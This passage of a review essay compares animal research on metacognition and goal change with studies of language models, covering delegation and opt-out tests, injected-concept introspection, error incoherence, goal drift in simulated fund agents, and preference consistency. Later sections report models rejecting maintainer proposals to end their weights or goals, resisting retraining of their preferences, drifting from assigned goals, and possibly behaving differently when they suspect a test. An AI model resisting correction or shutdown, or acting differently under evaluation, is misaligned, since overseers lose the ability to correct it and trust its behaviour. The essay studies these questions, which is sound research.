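Many of the 17 models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, still delegated more of the questions they had got wrong than of those they had got right. The correlations were weak, never above 0.3, and few models showed a correlation on all four sets of questions. Newer models did better on three of the sets, and the trend just missed statistical significance on the fourth. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for its team to beat both members working alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage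 points on two of the sets.

Because a model can be confidently wrong, its wrong answers are a poor measure of its doubt. For some models, Ackerman could also measure doubt from the probability the model gave each possible answer. These models tended to delegate questions on which they had earlier spread their probability more evenly over the options. This correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model and was again stronger in newer ones. A model can't use these probabilities while it is choosing, because the last step of its computation produces them. An earlier signal inside the model may influence both the probabilities and the decision to delegate.

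Response competition could produce the same correlation if a model delegates whenever it has no strong tendency toward any one answer. This explanation is less likely because models could still succeed when they had to say only whether they would answer or delegate. However, the models could see the question while they decided, whereas Hampton's monkeys chose before any test pictures appeared.

### Working out one's own answer

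The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can tell what answer it would give. The model sees a question from the first round, without its earlier answer, and is told that the answer was wrong and it should choose another. To do this, it has to work out what it would have said. Models often change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the model was told only that its answer had been lost. If a model changes 20% of its answers after this neutral message and 60% after being told it was wrong, it has made (60 − 20) / (100 − 20), or half, of the extra changes it should have made. The best models also made about half.

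A model could also change more answers by picking at random, choosing an option it rates as implausible, or becoming more erratic. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers in ways that none of these strategies could explain on both sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o Mini was one of the weakest models in the study, and several stronger models failed at least one check.

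Ackerman suspects that models of similar ability differed partly because of post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. In all but one of 16 comparisons, OpenAI's models answered questions themselves in the Delegate Game more often than their teammate's record justified, which may be why GPT-5 did poorly. Such a model could have a usable signal of doubt but rarely act on it, as capuchins may do when they take tests they are likely to fail.

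### Declining to answer

Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, gave an opt-out task to vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and to deep reinforcement-learning agents, which are neural networks that learn from rewards by trial and error. The systems could either try to tell apart two stimuli of varying similarity or decline to choose. They were rewarded for right choices and punished for wrong ones. The researchers found "some limited evidence" that the systems monitored their own uncertainty.

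An agent that has learned only from rewards cannot have copied its caution from human writing, but it may simply have learned which stimuli to avoid, as the programs in Le Pelley's simulations did.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) investigated what leads a model to answer or decline a question. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions with no way to decline and got 63.7% right. When the researchers added an option to decline and urged caution, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. This chosen-forced advantage of 5.4 points is close to the 6 points that Qu and colleagues found in their pooled animals, but small for a model that declined more than half the test. The model's confidence in the first round was still a much better predictor of which questions it would decline than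 their difficulty or wording. The researchers left out a fifth model that declined only 4% of the questions, much as Foote and Crystal set aside five of their rats.

Kumaran and colleagues then altered the activations of another model, Gemma 3. Activations are long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. The researchers found a pattern of activations associated with high confidence, and added or subtracted it while the model chose whether to answer. The share of questions it declined ranged from 66.5% with the strongest subtraction to 7.0% with the strongest addition.

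This shows that the pattern affects the choice, but the pattern may not represent confidence. The researchers found it by comparing trials in which the model strongly preferred its answer to declining with trials in which it preferred its answer only slightly. Adding the pattern could simply weaken the tendency to decline, which would be enough to explain the result under the response-strength model of animal choices.

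Another of their results is harder to explain that way. In a separate step, the researchers showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to rate in words how likely the answer was to be right. These ratings predicted accuracy less well than the model's answer probabilities did, but in all four models they helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues consider this consistent with a separate process that evaluates the answer, though not proof of one.

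### Two routes to the same score

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten fairly small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The correlation between the models' estimates and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards. Some of the gain may come from a change of method, because the researchers asked for the first estimates in words and read the later ones from the models' activations.

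On many questions, however, the trained models were really predicting their own consistency, meaning how strongly they favoured one answer over the others. For a question with *M* options, consistency is

1 − *H* / log *M*, with *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where each *p* is the probability that the model gives to one option. Suppose it gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours. If that option is right, its accuracy on the question is 0.97, and if it is wrong, 0.01. A model that judges by consistency will be equally confident in both cases.

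On medical questions, one model's predictions correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and at 0.81 with its accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The model had apparently learned which kinds of arithmetic problem it got wrong. When the researchers gave science or medical questions to models trained on arithmetic, the predictions again followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

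Yax and colleagues compare using consistency to first-person knowledge, and using a learned record of successes and failures to what an outside observer could learn by watching. A rat that has learned to decline medium-length noises is using such a record. In the models, the learned record gave the better score on tasks similar to those it was learned from but failed on others, so a high score can reflect less self-monitoring than a lower one. Consistency also has a limit, because a model may have learned a falsehood as firmly as a truth, in which case inspecting its own certainty will not reveal the mistake.

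### Noticing an injected concept

Researchers can add a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models as they read text in capital letters and subtracted the activations for an ordinary prompt. He then added the difference to the model's activations while it read a question about whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time, before writing anything from which they could have inferred the concept. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

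Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspect that the models detect only that something is odd. They added trials in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some subject. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third answer, the models still could not reliably distinguish injected thoughts from manipulated text.

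Singh and colleagues add that a simple rule could pass the original test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too high. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts detecting such a change as introspection if the report depends on the internal state and does more than translate it directly into words. Carruthers and Williams have a similar disagreement with other researchers about macaques.

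An easier question to study is whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks, as a hungry person knows she is hungry before anyone sees her eat. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model was the better predictor, but calls the overall evidence mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made a similar comparison between two small models and found that each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself.

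*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) also found no advantage when models guessed their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that the models relied on the style of their text. After writing a "crazy" sentence, they generally reported a high temperature regardless of the real setting, and another model could guess just as well from the same text.

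### What models have read and what they learn to deny

The guesses about temperature show how training on human writing can make a model appear to have self-knowledge. Lindsey says that training text gives models "a playbook" for acting like introspective agents. Animals don't learn from text, so a macaque that declines a test can't have picked up the behavior by reading that hard questions call for caution.

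A model's choices are better evidence of self-monitoring than its statements, but they can still reflect general cues to difficulty. Ackerman found that such cues often predicted whether a model would delegate a question as well as the model's own record did. Some of the cues were misleading. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they answered these more accurately than average.

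Training can also hide a signal. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model usually denied that anyone had injected a concept, even though its activations carried a clear sign of the injection. That sign faded in the last layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9% of injections instead of 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. This suggests that the document did more than make the model more inclined to say yes, which should have raised false alarms about as much as detections.

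Models can also attribute what they detect to the wrong source. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), vision-language models often reported an injected concept as something visible in a picture. When the researchers replaced the picture's activations early in processing with those for a plain grey image, correct reports of an injection returned. A model that fails such a test may therefore still have the relevant information.

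### Capability or post-training

Capability should be easier to compare with self-monitoring in language models than in animals, because every model can take the same test and hands, eyesight or appetite don't affect the result. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report in *Metacognition in LLMs* that larger models generally do better on tests of metacognition. But the evidence comes from a few studies, which tested either models with fewer than nine billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or large commercial models whose size is secret. Much more capable models have since replaced many of the large ones.

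Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, complicate the trend. In one study that Liu and colleagues describe, which used only tasks with digits, long reasoning improved models' answers but made the models worse at judging them. In some families, the smallest model was the best at judging its own answers. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) found that written reasoning helped models act on what they knew about themselves. No model did notably better than chance without it, and more capable models did no better than others. When models reasoned in writing, scores rose with ability, and several recent models matched people. However, a model that reasons in writing can reread its own draft, which gives it evidence about itself that an outsider could also use.

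A subject that is better at a task may find it easier to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so researchers try to measure self-monitoring relative to ability. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a common method, which divides meta-*d*′ (how well confidence separates right from wrong answers) by *d*′ (how well the subject does the task). A ratio of 1 means that the confidence judgements use all the available information.

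*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) withdrew its earlier ratios because the formula requires a choice between two alternatives. Applying it to open-ended questions had forced the ratio close to 1. With a different measure, the more accurate models tended to monitor themselves less efficiently on one set of questions (a rank correlation of −0.80), but there was no relationship on another set. The comparison covered only four models, and with so few, even a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in twelve.

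Experiments that change only the training are more informative. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used the injection test on successive versions of OLMo, a model whose developers publish it at each stage of training. After its initial training on text, OLMo reported injected thoughts about as often when there were none. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good replies, did not help. Reliable detection appeared only after preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of replies which one people or graders prefer. The researchers then gave the fine-tuned version short extra training of different kinds:

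| Extra training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Preferred and rejected replies, compared in pairs | +14.4 points |
| The same, with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |
| Preferred replies only, to imitate | −13.5 points |
| Pairs with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

Training on 5,000 pairs is unlikely to have made the model much more capable. Pairs from any subject area worked to some extent, so the ability to detect injections seems to have been a side effect of the training method. Post-training can also suppress this ability. Removing the pattern of activations behind refusals from Gemma 3 raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%.

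Lindsey also found that some older Claude models did better when Anthropic had trained them not to refuse, although their initial training was the same. The most capable models he tested still did best overall, so capability may contribute. But newer models usually differ from older ones in both capability and post-training. To separate these effects, a developer would have to give models of several sizes exactly the same post-training. Post-training can greatly change a model's score on this test without changing its capability much. This counts against a strict law linking the two and fits Häggström's suggestion that designers can vary how much a system reflects.

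### Family trees of models

Language models are also related to one another. Companies build new versions on old ones, outside developers adapt published models, and many small models are trained on a larger model's output, which is called distillation. Ackerman's 17 models came from six companies, so they may not count as 17 independent data points. To be statistically significant, a correlation must reach about 0.48 with 17 independent data points and 0.81 with six.

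*PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs family trees from what models write. It treats a prompt as a gene and the first few characters of the reply as the variant of that gene that a model carries. It then measures the distance between two models with a formula from population genetics:

*D* = −ln(Σ *pq* / √(Σ *p*² Σ *q*²)),

where *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities for each variant. Suppose one model starts its reply with "The" 80% of the time and "It" 20%. A model that splits 60 to 40 is at a distance of 0.06 from it, while one that splits 20 to 80 is at 0.75. Applied to 111 open models and 14 from OpenAI, the method put most known families on separate branches. *LLM DNA* (2025) used a different measure of distance and largely recovered the order in which models had developed, without using their release dates.

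Biologists' correction for ancestry could be applied using these trees, but it assumes that lineages only split. Distillation can carry a trait from one company's model to another's, and companies also train on much of the same public text. The choice of tree matters too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ran PhyloLM on 30 models and found that it ranked pairs by similarity differently from the paper's own method. The OLMo experiment avoids the need for this correction by changing a single model, and the researchers got a similar effect from preference optimisation in Gemma 3, a second lineage.

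### Lessons from apes that learned signs

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She may have invented a name, or she may have signed for the water and then for the bird. Her trainers had no estimate of how often such apt pairs would occur by chance.

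The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee called Nim. He recorded every exchange and counted the signs, but the recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One "sentence" of 16 signs only repeated a demand for an orange.

A prompt can cue a language model in the same way. Lindsey's question told the model that someone might have injected a thought. When *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, the model detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms. Striking transcripts can also mislead, so the rate of 20% matters more than the best example. Terrace also asked what a chimpanzee with no grammar would do. Singh's trials with odd prompts similarly test how a model would respond if it could detect only oddity.

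Summerfield and colleagues also object to the claim that models "know" when someone is testing them. The evidence for this claim is that models can sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, but a program can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Similarly, a model that can identify which questions are hard for language models in general may not know which are hard for itself.

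Too much scepticism can also mislead. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) warns against both overstating and understating how similar AI systems are to humans and other animals. As Summerfield and his colleagues point out, the first non-human to master human language was an AI system. A forecast in 1980 of whether machines would ever master language would probably have been too pessimistic if it was based on the apes' record.

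## Evidence on how goals change as AI systems grow more capable

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked volunteers to rank animals, famous people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and by coherence. He called an entity coherent if its behaviour fits a single consistent set of goals and does not undermine itself. The volunteers judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent, though one might expect the opposite if capable agents protect their goals, as Bostrom and Omohundro predict. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) presents this result alongside its own experiments on AI models.

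Four volunteers listed 60 entities in total. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. All of them had research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them his hypothesis, and nobody ranked the entities on both scales, so no rater could fit one ranking to the other. Within every category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters also judged AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence, so in their view coherence depends on the kind of entity as well as its intelligence.

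These are the raters' impressions rather than measurements. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that people might find a crow less coherent than a sea anemone only because the crow's aims are harder to guess. A clever animal may also have more aims. The behavior of someone who restores clocks and campaigns for a lower speed limit doesn't fit any single goal very well, but her aims don't conflict. The survey also could not show whether any entity's goals had ever changed.

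### Measuring inconsistency

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the rankings with measurements of error. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's error incoherence. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model gives each of two answers half the time:

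| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 and 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 11 and 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first model is always wrong in the same way, as a system pursuing the wrong goal might be, while the second is wrong in a different direction each time. The fourth model is much more accurate than the third, but its error incoherence is higher.

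The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On all of them, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers also divided the attempts at each science question into a shorter and a longer half. Errors were more incoherent in the longer half, though accuracy was about the same, and they found the same for software repairs with more actions. This suggests that the difficulty of the questions, which prompts longer reasoning, is not the only reason for the pattern.

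The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though that second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, as if they had learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

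A forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argued that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of a millionth would be almost perfectly "incoherent" but would rarely make mistakes. The post also argued that the paper overemphasized the exceptions, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments on size. A deceptive system could also produce varied, harmless-looking errors while it was being tested.

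A reply from the paper's side accepted part of this criticism, agreeing that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised version uses the term "error incoherence", and in their blog post Hägele and colleagues now call its relationship with intelligence inconsistent. One commenter defended the underlying idea, arguing that a very capable system with a settled but wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction, so scattered failures are some evidence against such a goal. Another pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to randomise, which would count as incoherence however well the system played.

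Even the revised claim supports few conclusions about goals. A student who gets a different wrong answer each time she works through a long sum still wants the right one. Scattered errors suggest that a model is unreliable at long tasks, but it could have one fixed goal, several goals or none.

### Drift over a long task

An AI agent might be told to manage an investment fund while keeping the carbon emissions of its companies low. If it buys a wind farm on one run and an oil company on the next, with the same information each time, its behaviour is inconsistent. If it starts with wind farms but gradually moves into oil as investors complain about profits, its goal has drifted. If it changes course because it judges that low emissions are not worth what they cost, it has revised its goal on reflection. It could end up with the same portfolio in all three cases.

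Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) simulated such a fund in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave the agent a system prompt, or standing instructions, to either maximise profits or minimise emissions. News stories and stakeholder emails then pressed it towards the other goal, but never instructed it to switch. The drift score measures how much less the agent follows its assigned goal under this pressure than without it. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its assigned goal without pressure, and 60% under pressure, scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

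All four models in the study drifted from their assigned goals. With a plain instruction, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was to minimise emissions. Telling the models firmly that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift in all four. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting.

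In another version, agents had to pursue profit first as a means of cutting emissions later. The longer this phase lasted, the worse they were at returning to their original goal. Arike and colleagues were looking for early signs that agents come to treat a means as an end, but they also found evidence that agents become more likely to continue earlier patterns as the record of a task grows. If this caused the failure, the agents were acting more like Adams's overtrained rats, which kept pressing a lever, than like agents that had come to value profit for its own sake.

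In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 rounds of trading, apart from minor fluctuations in the other models. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted reliably across versions of the experiment.

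Persuasion is an unlikely explanation for the inherited drift. Some of the stakeholders' emails argued for the competing goal and could have persuaded an agent to give in, but the same models had withstood the same kind of pressure when they traded from the start. The difference in the inherited case was the record of earlier trades.

Menon and colleagues also tested the reverse. After a model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, they rewrote its system prompt to call for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, whereas the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. Qwen3-235B abandoned its assigned goal in one experiment and kept pursuing an outdated one in the other. Both failures would make sense if it tends to continue whatever behavior is in its record.

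Newer models drifted less under the original pressure, the opposite of what one would expect if greater capability made agents more willing to change their goals. But these goals came from a prompt, and a model trained to follow instructions may pursue low emissions only because it was told to. If so, drift is a failure to carry out its deeper aim of following instructions, and less drift shows that it follows them more competently, not that it is more attached to any final goal.

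### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

Other researchers have tried to measure preferences that come from training instead of from a prompt. For Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, 23 language models chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*² that fitted the choices, so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

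P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. Larger models also had circular preferences less often, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce these cycles in a quarter of all trios of options, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

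Larger models' preferences were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. If they are right, the 23 models are not 23 independent pieces of evidence about how capability affects preferences.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, suspected that the consistency depended on asking questions without context. They had five models make more than 1.2 million choices, some without context and others while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the models' preferences stayed the same, but the finer rankings changed. The rate at which a model traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

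When the five models compared countries, the most capable, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the most sensitive to context. Its rankings differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between contexts, versus 15 for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B. Sonnet's values were not necessarily less stable, since a skilled writer adapts to a school essay or a video script and may choose the country with the "better vibes" to suit the piece. But because rankings can change with context, a consistent ranking under one set of conditions is weak evidence of a fixed final goal.

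Models can also become more consistent by doing arithmetic. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens in a game and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The sure amount at which a model switches options shows its attitude to risk. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should switch at about 10, which the researchers' method puts at about 9.5 because the offers were in whole tokens. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49.

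The newer GPT models also generally gave steadier answers when the researchers changed the answer format or reversed the options. Mikaelson and colleagues think this is because newer models more often just calculate the average payoff, which is the same whichever option comes first. Claude Opus 5 was an exception among the leading models. It was more averse to risk, and its switching point varied by about 0.3 tokens (one standard deviation) when the researchers repeated the same question, roughly ten times as much as for any other leading model in the comparison. Mikaelson and colleagues infer that models do not inevitably become more risk-neutral with scale.

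A model's stated preferences may also have little influence on what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that, in an earlier study, preferences predicted models' donation recommendations and refusals, but results for task performance were mixed or null. Rats that stop pressing a lever for food they have come to dislike provide better evidence of what they want, because the experiment measures their own effort.

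### Resistance to having preferences changed

Mazeika and colleagues also asked how models rank futures in which their own preferences have changed. Suppose a model strongly prefers peace to war and slightly prefers tea to coffee. If it resists changes to its values, it should rate a future in which it prefers war far below one in which it prefers coffee. The "corrigibility score" is the correlation between the size of each preference reversal and how highly the model rates the resulting future. The score fell as models grew, so larger models were more opposed to losing their strongest preferences.

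Häggström's argument about goal preservation would predict this trend, but part of it could come from noise, which weakens correlations here as it does in surveys of people's values. If the true correlation is −0.5 in models of every size, and each of the two measures has a reliability of 0.3 in a small model and 0.9 in a large one, the observed correlation will be −0.15 in the small model and −0.45 in the large one. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices are less noisy. They also say that their findings do not show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

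Experiments on a single model avoid comparing models of different sizes. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model would go along with text inserted into its output that contradicted its usual preference. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted more when it expressed the original preference more consistently. When the text was inserted into its reasoning, it resisted 48.7% of the time on low-stakes questions and 86.8% on high-stakes ones. Some preferences are evidently more firmly fixed than others, but this could reflect how thoroughly training reinforced them rather than the model's judgement about which ones matter.

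The order of training also matters. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared models that had reached the same final preference by different routes, and found that what they had learned in an earlier stage of training partly determined how easily that preference could be flipped. Two models of similar ability can therefore express the same value but differ in how readily they would lose it.

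Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, changed models' resistance directly. They gave five open models extra training on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights (its trained parameters), its goal or its preferences. The statements expressed no wishes and made no value judgements. The models then considered proposals by a maintainer to end one of these things permanently. Compared with the originals, the models became more likely to reject the change that would end whatever they had learned to call "I":

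| What "I" refers to | Change in rejection rate |
|---|---|
| The weights | +45 points |
| The running process | +52 points |
| The family of related models | +27 points |
| The goal | +8 points |
| The preferences | +24 points |

The models rejected other changes less often in 14 of 20 cases, so the training had mostly redirected their resistance instead of increasing it overall. A model trained to identify with its goal approved its own shutdown 95% of the time if an identical system would take over its work, and 52% of the time if an unrelated system would. Omohundro's argument predicts a similar willingness to be replaced, since an agent that cares only about its goal has no further reason to care which system pursues it.

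Hao and Ho gave the models extra training on 1,200 short exchanges for each version of "I", which is unlikely to have made them much more capable. Resistance to change can therefore vary widely while capability stays about the same. However, the models only chose between options in written scenarios, and they may have been working out what a character with that identity would choose.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which some models also acted to keep their preferences from being retrained. Such cases show that trained systems can act to preserve their goals, but not how common this is or whether it increases with capability. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. A model that does may accept a change it would otherwise resist, or act out the resistance it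 thinks the test scenario calls for, so neither response is reliable evidence of what it would do outside a test.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A more direct test of reflective goal revision is to let a model reconsider what it should be like. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to write and revise their own system prompts, starting from an empty one. A model could draft a prompt, try it out in conversations, adopt or reject it, and declare that it had finished. Stroganov gave the model no aim in some runs, and in others asked it to make itself happier or to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. Each model completed nine runs, for a total of 54.

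All six models repeatedly wrote that they valued honesty, clarity and curiosity, and these values persisted through many rounds of rewriting. One GPT-4o run lasted 101 versions. In GPT-4o's self-improvement runs, typically about 30% of the distinct words in each new prompt were new, but the values changed little. At one point it called a new version a remarkable evolution when it had mostly swapped adjectives and section titles.

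The models differed most in when they stopped. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, usually within a few versions. GPT-5.1 did so in four of nine, Gemini-3 Pro in two and GPT-4o in one. Claude Opus 4.5 also rejected 72% of its own drafts, while GPT-4o rejected under 4%. The two Claude models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3 Pro all date from late 2025, so model generation does not explain why some of them kept revising and others stopped.

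The models kept the same core values even when invited to choose others, which could support the view that capable agents preserve their goals. But a model that describes itself as honest and curious may only be repeating how its developers trained it to describe itself. Stroganov examined what the prompts said, not whether the models became more or less honest. Rewriting a prompt also leaves the weights unchanged, so the values from training continue to guide each revision. In a clear case of reflective revision, a model would identify a value it had been acting on, give a reason for rejecting it, and then act differently without being reminded of the change.

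*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effects on behaviour. Researchers assigned different values, such as openness or conservation, to coding agents that repeatedly improved themselves. When the agents could also edit these values, those that began with openness did worse, those that began with conservation did better, and the differences in performance shrank to about a third. The edits may have weakened the assigned values and let the model's trained habits take over. Performance scores can't show whether any agent judged its value to be mistaken.

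### How training and evolution produce goals

Evolution shapes animals' goals indirectly. It spreads tendencies that help animals have more offspring, even if the animals don't want offspring. Training also shapes a model's goals indirectly, by strengthening whatever tendencies produce the replies its developers prefer.

Both processes can therefore produce agents whose goals differ from what the process selected for. This makes it more likely that in AI systems, as in animals, success at a task does not reveal what the agent wants. It does not make it more likely that AI systems will reflect on their goals and revise them, because an agent can have goals its makers never intended and never question them.

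In the animal experiments, goals usually changed for bodily reasons, such as illness, hunger or a shortage of salt. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) describes animal drives as a hierarchy that is built on self-preservation and shifts with age, injury and learning. Language models have no hunger or sickness to change their goals, which Heylighen says they take from the user's prompt. Patterns of goal change that depend on bodily needs are therefore less likely to carry over to them. Models can still have reason to reflect when they face conflicts, for instance between an instruction and a trained preference.

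Animals also keep learning throughout their lives. A rat that discovers a food disgusts it will still remember this a week later, and a person can spend years reconsidering a career. Such learning lets small changes build up, and it gives an agent time to live with a new goal and find out whether it still endorses that goal. Minai argues that capable artificial agents will also need lifelong learning, which could erase their "factory settings" gradually or by deliberate choice. If developers build such agents, patterns from animals and people will become more relevant to AI.

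Most language models have fixed weights after release. If a model reasons its way to abandoning a goal in one conversation, the next conversation normally starts from the same weights. Stored notes or an editable prompt can preserve the change, but only as text that the unchanged weights interpret. This makes a model less likely than an animal to revise its own goals in a lasting way. Goals may still change a great deal from one version to the next, but those changes come from the developer retraining the model. This resembles selection changing a population more than an individual changing its mind.

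As Heylighen notes, models also absorb values from human writing. That writing includes accounts of people questioning their lives, so models may pick up human patterns of reflection more readily than those of other animals. But because models would be imitating these patterns, finding them in a model would not show that capability had produced them.

The largest difference may be that developers choose what to reward. A company can write down a plan for how much its AI system should question its goals, whereas natural selection involves no planning. According to Hao and Ho, OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, bars them from pursuing self-preservation or the accumulation of resources as ends in themselves. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes how Anthropic's first constitution for its Claude models gave them short, precise rules, while the current one favours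 broad values and good judgement.

Developers do not always get the model they intend. Hägele and colleagues distinguish between a model failing to meet its training objective and the objective failing to match what the developers wanted. Even so, if developers can vary how much a model reflects, as Häggström suggested, any link between capability and goal revision in animals is less likely to hold for AI systems.
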